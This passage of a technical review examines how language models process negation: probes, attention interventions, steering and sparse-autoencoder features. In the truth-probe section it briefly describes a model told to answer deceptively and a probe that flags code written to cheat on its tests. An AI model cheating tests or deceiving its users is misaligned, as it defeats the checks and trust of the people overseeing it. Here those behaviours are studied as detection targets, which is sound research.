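A model can be sensitive to negation on a pair and still prefer "frog" after the negated prompt. Llama is sensitive on 97.4 percent of the pairs but correct on 50.5 percent of the negated prompts, so on at least 46.9 percent of the pairs its preference shifted in the right direction and it still gave the wrong answer. Those pairs make up nearly 95 percent of its errors.

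The figures show that a model can mishandle negation even when a probe can decode it. They don't show that the model ignores negation. If Llama treated "not" and "indeed" alike, it would prefer "frog" after both, and would get only 4.8 percent of negated prompts right, namely those where it prefers the wrong answer in the affirmative version. It actually gets 50.5 percent right, so "not" reverses its preference about half the time. In the remaining prompts, the negation signal nearly always affects the output, but other influences outweigh it.

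Sensitivity is a lenient measure, since a tiny shift counts as much as a large one, and a model whose preferences moved at random would score about 50 percent. To rule out chance, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two candidate answers with arbitrary tokens and repeated this 500 times for each model. The average shift between the real answers was larger than almost all of the random ones ($p < 0.002$). To check that the results didn't depend on their choice of answers, they also averaged over several correct and several incorrect answers per prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 52.8 and 64.2 percent, and sensitivity stayed above 97 percent. Part of the shift may come from "indeed" making "frog" more likely, but this alone is unlikely to explain why half the preferences reverse.

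### From "not" to an answer

The prediction forms at the last token of the prompt, so information about "not amphibian" must reach it from the word "amphibian". To find which layers carry this information, Zhou and colleagues restricted the last token's attention to itself and the first token of the text, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. This is a fairly mild intervention because attention heads tend to attend to the first token when they have no information to move. On these prompts, the last token already places between 64 and 80 percent of its attention on those two positions.

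Blocking attention around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, so the answers depend on the information attention adds there. Blocking it around layer 17 raised accuracy, and blocking it in much later layers made little difference. An interchange intervention, which gave the last token the attention outputs from the affirmative prompt, also suggested that the middle layers matter.

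Zhou and colleagues then asked what the attention around layer 14 contributes. They used the logit lens, which multiplies the attention output by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The result shows which tokens that output would make more or less likely if it went straight to the prediction. The promoted tokens included "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Zhou and colleagues call this construction, meaning that the model represents what remains when Y is ruled out, rather than only marking Y as excluded. The same attention outputs also suppressed Y itself. When Y was "Europe", they made "Europe" and "Europeans" less likely.

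To count such cases, they had a language model inspect the ten tokens that attention promoted most in each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one token related to "not Y" for more than 80 percent of prompts, but found one related to Y among the most suppressed tokens for just over 30 percent. Both counts peaked at layer 14, where blocking attention did the most damage. The criterion is generous, though, because a single match among a prompt's 90 promoted tokens is enough. The count also covers only negated prompts, so it doesn't show how often "solid" or "America" would appear without "not".

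When Zhou and colleagues blocked attention at the last token from layer 17 of Llama to the end, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. This improvement led them to attribute the errors to some attention heads in the later layers, which link "amphibian" with "frog" because the two words often occur together, even when "not" comes before "amphibian". With attention blocked, accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal, so by layer 17 the model had already gathered most of what it needed for them.

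The bias seems to arise early in training. Across OLMo-2's training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage. This would fit a model that learns common associations first and only later partly learns to override them.

However, the late shortcut explains only some of the errors, so the rest must have another cause. In Llama, blocking the shortcut removed about a third of the errors, and even this figure is slightly inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report the score.

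### How often current models repeat their answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, in which the models write their own answers. They took questions from six existing benchmarks on facts, reasoning and images, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which "Paris" is a good answer and "Madrid" is not. They removed questions that were ungrammatical or ambiguous, or in which the negation didn't apply to the whole question, which left 105,048 examples.

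They counted only the cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly, between a third and just over half of the total. Otherwise, a wrong answer could come from missing knowledge. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim had raised this problem about earlier negation tests. The repetition rate below is the share of the counted cases in which the model gave the same answer to the negated question. The last column shows how many of the changed answers were at least of the right kind, such as a city when the question asks for one.

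| Model | Repeats its original answer (%) | Changed answers of the right kind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

The figures for Llama and OLMo leave out the two image benchmarks because those models only process text. Two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, do no better than the largest Gemma model. Within the Gemma family, larger models repeat themselves less. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 finding by Truong and colleagues that larger models could be less sensitive to negation unless they had been trained to follow instructions. All the Gemma models in the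 table have had this training.

Two patterns in the errors suggest what goes wrong. When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. Yet a model that is confident that Madrid is the capital of Spain should be better at avoiding Madrid when asked for a city that is not the capital. Models also gave certain answers to negated questions especially often. When the original answer was one of these, the repetition rate was higher in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

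Some of the repetition may come from the questions themselves. Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?", and Yoon and colleagues checked the questions for grammar and meaning but deliberately not for naturalness. A model that answers "Madrid", as though "not" were a typing error, would count as failing, though some people might answer the same way.

### Failure rates depend on the task

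The same model can do much better with "not" in a different setting. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models small sets of rules. In one set, *a* is true if *b* is true, *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. The last three rules form a loop and can't all hold at once, so the status of *a* depends on which of several logical systems one uses to interpret "not". Under the four in the test, the result for *a* is "yes", "no", "undefined" or a computation that never ends.

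Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly when the prompt stated which system to use. OpenAI's older o4-mini got 94.8 percent right. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31 and 74 percent, depending on the model and the system. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore applied explicit rules about "not" without error in these puzzles, but it repeated its original answer to 40 percent of the questions Yoon and colleagues asked. The puzzles give it definitions to work through, and no familiar answer like "Madrid" competes with the correct one.

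Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about moral dilemmas, in the forms "They should do this" and "They should not do this". A consistent model that disagrees with one should usually agree with the other. Four small open models disagreed with the first form 76 percent of the time and with the second 77 percent of the time, so adding "not" hardly changed their average rate of disagreement. A model can consistently reject both statements if it holds that the action is optional, but human coders found that position in only 1 of 198 responses. Elkins and Chun also found that forced agree-or-disagree answers overstate how often models endorse an action, so the true inconsistency is probably smaller.

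Most commercial models were steadier, though several still shifted substantially. A version of xAI's Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57 percent less sensitive to wording than the version that doesn't. That comparison includes more complicated rewordings as well as the simple "not".

Accuracy also depends on the form of the negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports very different accuracy for the same negation written as a prefix and as the word "not". A single failure rate for negation is therefore of little use without the model, the task and the form of negation tested.

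### A negation signal that many questions share

Yoon and colleagues studied the internals of four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to find out how "not" changes an answer. For this part they used questions the model had answered correctly, for instance by answering "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Negation changes the log-odds between the new and the original answer, and they measured each intervention by its shift, which is the percentage of that change the intervention undoes. A shift of zero means no effect, and 100 percent means the model's preference is back to what it was without negation.

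Yoon and colleagues first replaced the information that attention carries between particular groups of words. Replacing it on the direct path from "not" to the last token of the prompt had almost no effect, a shift of 1.3 percent. Replacing it between "not" and the words that determine the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", caused a shift of 15.1 percent in layers 8 to 11. The information then moved from those words to the last token in layers 22 to 25, where the shift was 21.9 percent.

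They then compared the residual stream at the last token of each negated question with that of the original question. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about. At layer 22, their average cosine similarity to the mean difference was 0.853. Since the questions have different answers, a shared direction can't specify any particular answer, such as "Paris". It seems to act as a general signal for later layers to change the answer.

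To test whether the signal has this effect, they steered the model by subtracting the mean difference from the vector at the last token. At the most effective layer, up to 48.6 percent of the answers went back to the original; for example, "Paris" became "Madrid" again. Later attention and MLP outputs also moved towards their values on the original question. The mean difference between two groups is one of the simplest linear probes, so in this case a direction that a probe could find also influences the answer.

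The evidence for such a signal is strong for the Gemma models and much weaker for the other two. The table shows how often each model gave the original answer before and after the subtraction, at one fixed layer per model.

| Model | Original answer, no change (%) | Original answer, signal subtracted (%) | Shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8 | 40.1 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6 | 41.8 | 24.6 |
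| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.6 | 19.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1 | 11.6 | 0.5 |

The choice of layer explains some of the contrast. In a separate test on factual questions, subtracting the signal produced a shift of 21.0 percent at layer 14 of Llama, but only 5.0 percent at layer 16 of Qwen.

Yoon and colleagues found three kinds of change in Gemma 3 12B after the signal arrives. Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", the word from which the model would retrieve "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of" and favour city names in general. Certain MLP neurons then favour particular cities. Giving five selected heads and 256 selected neurons the values they have on the original question produced a shift of 35.2 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for randomly chosen heads and neurons. These components matter, but most of the effect of negation must also depend on other parts of the model.

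### Why the correction sometimes fails

When a model answers "Madrid" to the negated question, the mechanism might be either inactive or active but too weak. Yoon and colleagues compared successes and failures in Gemma 3 12B and found evidence for the second explanation. In one head that normally helps retrieve the original answer, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it failed.

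For 150 questions, the model succeeded with one form of negation and failed with another, for example succeeding with "not" and failing with "by no means". Within these questions, attention to the answer words was 16.2 percent in the failures and 8.5 percent in the successes, so the difference can't simply come from some questions being harder.

They then artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failures. Doubling the effect of negation on the 256 neurons reduced the share of repeated answers from 100 to 58.6 percent. Removing what five attention heads carried from words like "Spain" reduced it only to 94.9 percent, and doing both reduced it to 57.6 percent. In the other three models, doing both left between 54 and 67 percent of the answers unchanged. Strengthening the changes that produce correct answers therefore often fixes wrong ones, but many failures remain.

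The link with confidence suggests that negation has more difficulty changing a strongly supported answer. In a simple model, the original answer leads by $m$, negation pushes against it by a fixed amount $k$, and the answer changes only when $k > m$. However, Yoon and colleagues measured how much the selected attention heads support the original answer in the question without "not", and found that this support was no stronger in failures than in successes. In Gemma 3 4B, it was weaker in failures. The extra support for confidently held answers must come from elsewhere in the network, or confidence may be correlated with some other cause of failure.

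A training experiment also fits the idea of a correction that points the right way but is too small. Yoon and colleagues took the change that "not" causes in Gemma 3 12B's output scores, enlarged it until another answer overtook the original one by a set margin, and trained the model to produce the result:

$$\text{target} = s(x_{\text{orig}}) + \beta\,[\,s(x_{\text{neg}}) - s(x_{\text{orig}})\,], \qquad \beta \ge 1,$$

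where $s$ stands for the scores of all possible next tokens and $\beta$ is the factor of enlargement. Repetition fell from 41.9 to 3.5 percent on new questions of the kind used in training, and from 53.1 to 15.0 percent on the other five benchmarks. Ordinary training on example answers reduced repetition about as much, so the improvement alone doesn't confirm the explanation. But that training made the model fall back on a few stock answers, which the enlarged correction mostly avoided.

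Some failures occur in models that have no working mechanism for negation. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, scores close to chance on artificial logic tasks and relies on which words occur, without combining them. A probe could still detect "not" in such a model, so each model needs separate tests to determine whether a failure comes from a weak correction or from no correction.

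### Constructing an alternative or suppressing the original answer

A third study, the 2026 workshop paper *How Language Models Compute Negation*, examines how Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models handle negation in factual statements. It finds that the model first merges negation into its information about the relation, such as "the capital of", and passes the result on in the middle and later layers. The model then attends less to the subject, such as "Spain". Negation therefore isn't a separate step that flips the answer at the end. The study attributes the models' errors to the number of stages negation has to modify, not to a lack of access to the negation signal.

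| Study | Where "not" has its first effect | How the answer changes | Why models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Language Models Process Negation* | On the negated phrase | Mostly by constructing "not Y", less by suppressing Y | Late attention restores the shortcut answer |
| Yoon and colleagues | On the words that set the kind of answer | By suppressing the original answer and promoting a favourite | The correction is too weak, or the favourite is the original answer |
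| *How Language Models Compute Negation* | On the relation | Partly through less attention to the subject | Negation has to modify several stages of recall |

The studies agree that information about "not" first reaches nearby words and only later the position where the answer forms. The workshop study and Yoon and colleagues also both found reduced attention to words like "Spain". The studies disagree mainly about how the model arrives at the new answer. According to Zhou and colleagues, the new answer depends on what the prompt excludes, so "not gas" leads to "solid" and "not in Asia" leads to "America". Yoon and colleagues found that the neurons in Gemma promote much the same candidates within a category whatever the original answer was. If they promote "Paris" most among cities, that answer is right when the prompt asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when it asks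 the same about France.

This matters for composition, the strongest grade of use, which requires the model to combine negation with the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Construction as Zhou and colleagues describe it would be composition, at least for these prompts. But a model can also produce correct answers much of the time without combining the two, by suppressing the leading answer and promoting a fixed default.

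The prompts could explain the disagreement. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names what to exclude, and many such phrases have a natural opposite or leave obvious alternatives, as "not a gas" leaves "solid" and "liquid". "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the model would have to retrieve "Madrid" in order to exclude it, and "not Madrid" has no obvious opposite. A model could therefore construct an alternative for the first kind of prompt and rely on suppressing the excluded answer for the second. The simplest test would be to run each study's prompts on the other's models, which neither study did. The models also differ, as Zhou and colleagues studied models without instruction training.

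The evidence for construction is also less direct than the evidence that the middle layers matter. Blocking attention near layer 14 shows that the model needs something from there, and the logit lens shows that words like "solid" are among the tokens it promotes. Neither experiment removes only the constructed part to see whether the answer changes. The neurons that Yoon and colleagues describe as promoting alternatives, meanwhile, seem to work mainly by suppression. Doubling their response to negation lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.26 and that of the alternative by 1.06, so the alternative gained only relative to the original.

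The explanations of failure are easier to combine. A late shortcut that adds support for "frog" and a correction that subtracts too little both leave "frog" ahead. Blocking the shortcut fixed only about a third of Llama's errors. *Don't Think of the White Bear* describes a similar conflict after an instruction not to mention something. Early layers suppress the forbidden word, but a few attention heads in the middle layers make it more likely again.

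### What sparse features recovered of the mechanism

Zhou and colleagues also used SAE features to examine how Llama-3.1-8B gets from "not Y" to a specific answer. They started from the direction that separates the two candidate answers at the output,

$$d = u(y_-) - u(y_+),$$

where $u(y)$ is the vector the model uses to score token $y$. The contribution of any component is the dot product of its output with $d$, after the model's final normalisation. They looked for MLPs that contribute more to the correct answer on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one, and more than when they blocked attention. The MLPs that met both conditions were mostly in layers 17 to 25. They then split the output of each into SAE features and scored the features in the same way.

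Of about 50 features inspected for each of roughly 20 prompts, only 13 in total clearly promoted the right kind of answer, and they covered 8 of the prompts. For the other prompts, either the features made no sense to a human reader or all the attribution went to the SAE's reconstruction error. In the second case, the features did not capture the part of the activation that pushed towards the correct answer.

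The features that did turn up help produce the correct answer to a negated prompt by promoting words related to that answer, but they are not negation features in the usual sense. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For materials that are not gases at room temperature, another promoted "metal" and "silver". These features should be just as active in affirmative text about Windows or metals, so a probe trained to detect negation across many topics would probably give them little weight. The scores also measure only a feature's direct contribution to the output, and Zhou and colleagues didn't switch the features off to see whether the answers changed.

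## Features that predict negation and features that change the output

Step 4 of the argument is that later computation in the model uses the features the probe relies on. A feature's probe weight shows only how it helps the probe, which is a separate classifier, so picking the features with the largest weights doesn't reliably identify the ones the model uses. The probe can give a large weight to a feature with no information about negation and zero weight to one the model depends on.

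### Large weights on uninformative features

Suppose that feature A responds to both negation and formal language, and feature B only to formal language. Let $n$ be 1 for negated texts and 0 for affirmative ones, and let $f$ be 1 for formal texts and 0 for informal ones. The activations are

$$z_A = n + f, \qquad z_B = f.$$

| Text | $z_A$ | $z_B$ | $z_A - z_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, affirmative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
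| Informal, negated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Formal, affirmative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Formal, negated | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Feature A can't separate the two groups by itself, because the value 1 occurs in both. The best threshold on A classifies three of the four kinds of text correctly. Subtracting B from A removes the formality and leaves only $n$, so a probe with weights of +1 on A and −1 on B makes no errors. B's weight is as large as A's, although B averages 0.5 in both groups and doesn't predict negation by itself.

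Suppose that later layers use A but not B. Ablating B then makes the probe classify formal affirmative texts as negated but doesn't change the model's output, so the probe's errors are not evidence that the model uses B.

Statisticians call a variable like B a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned about suppressors in brain research, where researchers had often treated large classifier weights as evidence that a brain region takes part in a task. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. This weight is useful because it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true label from 0.83 to 0.92.

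More elaborate ways of scoring features have the same problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists popular explanation methods that also credit suppressors, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. Its example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading, and these methods would then mark age as important.

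For a linear probe there is a simple correction. With $s = w^\top z$ as the probe's score before the constant is added, the 2013 paper replaces each weight with

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

which measures how strongly feature $i$ varies with what the probe extracts. In the example, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B. In simulations with 64 channels and a known signal, Haufe and colleagues found that the raw weights of logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65, and the correction raised it to at least 0.96. A probe with few non-zero weights is therefore shorter to read, but its weights can still mislead.

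Many builders choose features by their difference in means, which also gives B a score of zero and would normally exclude it before the probe is fitted. This exclusion is less reliable if the negated training texts happen to be more formal than the others. Both methods find features that vary with negation, but neither shows whether later layers use those features.

### Duplicate, split and absorbed features

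A probe can make the opposite error, giving a small weight to a feature that matters, when two features respond to the same thing. If their activations are identical, the probe can split a total weight of 2 between them in any proportion without changing its predictions or the L1 penalty. If one feature's activations are 5 percent larger, the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on that feature, because a smaller weight then gives the same predictions. But the two features can have different decoder directions, and the later layers may use only the direction of the feature with zero weight.

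A penalty on squared weights instead divides the weight evenly among duplicate features, so each of ten duplicates gets a tenth of it and may drop out of a list of the most important features.

The features a probe relies on most can depend on its training settings, even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes for truth with several strengths of regularisation, and training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent. With weak regularisation, about 23 of the top 30 features were the same as without any, but with the strongest, only about 4 were.

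SAEs also divide concepts in ways that affect a probe's weights. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". This is feature splitting, in which a larger or sparser SAE has several narrow features where another has one broad feature. An SAE might likewise have one feature for "not" and another for "never". If "never" is rare in the probe's training texts, an L1 penalty can set the weight of its feature to zero, even if the model relies on that feature whenever the word occurs.

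Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose that an SAE has a general negation feature that fires on "not", "no" and most other cues, and a second feature for the word "never". Let $u$ be the direction for negation and $v$ the direction for whatever else is specific to "never", both of length one and at right angles. At "never", the activation is $u + v$. The SAE can represent it in two ways:

$$1 \cdot u + 1 \cdot v \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

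Both reconstructions are exact, but the first needs two active features with a total strength of 2, while the second needs one feature with a strength of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. The general feature then does not activate on "never", and the "never" feature supplies the negation direction along with everything else about the word.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the SAE feature for the more common one stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present.

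Chanin and colleagues also traced a real case in Gemma-2-2B. A feature in layer 3 fires on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", which activates a separate feature. The "short" feature has only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with a probe for "starts with S", but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction to the residual stream. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Once they had removed the part of the feature that lies along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

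"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, several hundred of them, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The paper studies spelling, so the absorption of a general negation feature into a "never" feature is hypothetical, but the conditions for it are present, since "never" always carries negation. If it happened in "The room will never be ready", the general feature would already be at zero, and ablating it would leave the model's answer unchanged. That result would look like evidence that the model doesn't use negation, when the model may be reading it from the "never" feature.

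### A truth probe and the model's answers

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the features closest to a probe's direction are the ones that affect a model's answers. Their probe detects whether a statement is true, not whether it is negated, although half of the twelve sets of statements are negated, as in "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". To find the truth direction, they fitted the activations to two labels at once, one for truth and one for negation, and kept only the part for truth. A probe for negation would be closer to the part they left out.

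Gemma-2-9B-Instruct received a statement and an instruction to answer deceptively, then responded "True" or "False". The probe on the layer 20 residual stream at the last token of the prompt separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE for that layer in two ways.

The first ranking measures alignment with the probe. For a probe direction $w$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, the score is $|w^\top d_i|$. It ignores how often or how strongly the feature fires. The second ranking measures how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature:

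$$G_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\right|\,\right], \qquad M = \mathrm{logit}(\text{True}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{False}),$$

where a logit is the model's score for a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The gradient estimates how much $M$ would change if the feature's activation changed slightly.

The two top-16 lists had 2 features in common, and the two top-200 lists had 22. The expected overlaps by chance are about 0.02 and 2.4, so the rankings are related, but most features near the top of one are not near the top of the other.

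Next, they ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed between "True" and "False". One set, the shared features, came from the overlap of the two rankings, using much longer lists because the top-16 lists overlap so little. Another set contained the features that contribute most to the probe's score on these statements. A feature's contribution depends on both its alignment and its activation. The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements.

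| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed (%) | Change in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and activation | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Alignment only | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Gradient only | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Ablating the features chosen by alignment alone changed the probe's score more than three times as much as ablating the shared features, but it changed the model's answers only half as often. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the smaller effect on answers, because ablating the aligned features removed 13.9 percent of the activation's length, while ablating the shared ones removed only 5.7 percent. The model still responded with "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers don't come from garbled output.

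The paper's title suggests a wider gap between what the probe finds and what the model uses than the results show. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1 percent of the answers, so the model depends on that direction to some extent. Removing the features that contribute most to the probe's score changed almost as many, 17.6 percent, and only 3 of those features were among the 16 best aligned with the probe direction. The probe therefore helped identify features that affect the answer when Tiwari and colleagues combined its information with activation strength, but ranking features by the geometry of the weights alone failed.

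It is also unclear how far these answers reflected a judgement about whether the statements were true. Before any ablation, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Ablating the shared features changed 86 of the 710 answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Ablating features that just made the word "True" more likely would produce the same pattern. Tiwari and colleagues rightly take the consistent direction of these changes as a sign of causal control, but control over the choice of word is a weaker finding than control over a judgement about the statement.

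The effect was also smaller for negated statements. Ablating the shared features changed 44 of 420 answers on affirmative statements and 24 of 420 on negated ones (totals added up from the paper's counts by category). The share of answers that changed ranged from zero for classes of animals to 24 percent for translations. For animals, though, answers changed more often on the negated statements than on the affirmative ones.

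The gap was narrower on statements not used to produce the rankings. Ablating 28 shared features changed 12.2 percent of answers, while ablating 28 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5 percent. All these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE, so they show that weight geometry can mislead, but not how often.

The SAE itself also needs checking, because its reconstruction can lose most of a probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to a Qwen3-8B probe that detects code written to cheat on its tests. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26 percent of the probe's signal, and the rest was in the error term. Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed about a third of its classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the original activations.

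### Features that track the input and features that drive the output

A negation probe learns from labels that describe the input, so training favours features that respond to the input. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separately measure how closely a feature tracks input tokens and how strongly it affects output tokens. For each feature, they first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most.

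A feature's input score is the share of the tokens on which it fires most strongly that also appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the listed tokens become likelier:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

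Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third. A feature in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it had little effect until the model began to repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent text about hair.

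This distinction matters when choosing features by what activates them. On AxBench, a standard test of steering, Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores and raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to the lower scores that the AxBench paper reported for SAEs.

Some features affect which tokens the model outputs, such as the "Windows" feature that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama. A feature that fires on "not" instead tracks the input. Such a feature is excellent for a negation probe but may not promote any particular word.

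A feature with a low output score can still influence the output through later layers, without promoting any token directly. This applies to features in the middle layers, where negation probes usually work best and where Arad and colleagues found low values for both scores. The neutral prompt is also a poor test for negation because it contains no claim to reverse.

The effects of SAE features seem to normally depend on context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the output of Gemma-2-2B changed. Few features had the same effect in every context. Features involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to have effects that varied in a small number of ways. Features involved in operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt mostly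 had scattered effects, since the correct output depended on what the model had to copy. Hoang and colleagues didn't study negation, but reversing a claim resembles copying because the right output depends on the rest of the text. But scattered effects alone would not be evidence of composition, because a feature with no clear role could also produce them.

### Good separation without reliable steering

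Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, compare how well features steer a model's output with how well they separate texts. They gave ten AI agents 20 concepts, including the Portuguese language, cats and earnings reports, and asked them to find one matching feature for each among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agents wrote test sentences, saw which features fired, and submitted one. The benchmark then tested each submitted feature on new texts, some deliberately confusing, such as English texts about Portuguese.

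The separation score is $100 \times (2\,\mathrm{AUC} - 1)$, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best agent averaged 92.9, or an AUC of about 0.96. Features chosen by human experts scored 98.9. For steering, a language model rated how strongly the output expressed the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the increase in this rating over the higher of two baselines, normal output and output steered with a random direction, as a percentage of the scale. The best agent scored 31.5 and the expert features scored 57.8.

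Even features that separated texts almost perfectly achieved little more than half of the possible gain. Tan and colleagues conclude that many features with near-perfect separation do not make reliable steering directions. Separation and steering were more closely linked in the Portuguese task. Three of the agents' features had separation scores above 90, and all three made the model write Portuguese, with steering scores between 84 and 89. Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature with a separation score of only 42, and it had no steering effect. Across all 20 tasks, however, good separation did not guarantee successful steering.

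The two scores also measure different things, so their values aren't directly comparable. Separation depends only on how texts are ranked, while a full steering score requires every answer to change completely. Steering can show that a feature makes the model write about a concept, but this doesn't show that the model uses the feature when it reads about that concept.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that steering works less well than it could when it uses only the features with the highest statistical scores. It recommends also including features whose directions resemble a probe's direction, because these tended to steer comparably well. Tiwari and colleagues found this kind of alignment a poor guide, but the two results may be compatible. Steering adds a direction whether or not the feature is active, whereas ablation has an effect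 only when the feature is active. Alignment could therefore matter more for steering than for finding the features that normally produce an answer.

### A matching experiment for negation

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have ranked the features of a negation-presence probe by weight and then tested whether the model uses them. Such an experiment could start with short texts followed by a question, such as "The door is not locked. Is the door locked?" The correct answer after the negated text should be "no" for half the questions and "yes" for the other half, as with "Is the door unlocked?" Otherwise, features that only make "no" more likely could pass the test, as features that favoured "True" could have in the truth experiment.

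The probe should read the words of the sentence rather than the end of the question, at a layer early enough that attention has not yet copied the information about negation to the last token. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because attention had already copied the first letter to the last token and ablating features at the original word had little effect. A negation experiment at too late a layer would miss the model's use of negation for the same reason.

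The researcher would then rank the features by the size of three quantities:

$$w_i, \qquad w_i\,(\bar z_i^{\,\text{neg}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{aff}}), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,\big(z_i(x') - z_i(x)\big)\right].$$

The first measure is the feature's weight in the probe. The second is the feature's contribution to the difference between the probe's average scores for negated and affirmative texts, which is zero for the formality feature B. The third estimates how much of the change in the model's answer comes from the feature. Here $m$ is the model's preference for "yes", $x$ is the affirmative text and $x'$ is the negated one. Unlike the gradient ranking of Tiwari and colleagues, the third measure accounts for how much negation changes the feature. Since the two kinds of question have opposite answers, the researcher should calculate this measure separately for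 each kind and then combine the absolute values.

To test each ranking, the researcher would use an interchange intervention, running the model on the affirmative text while setting the ranking's top 16 features to their values from the negated text. The affirmative text would have a neutral word such as "indeed" where the negated text has "not", to keep the two aligned.

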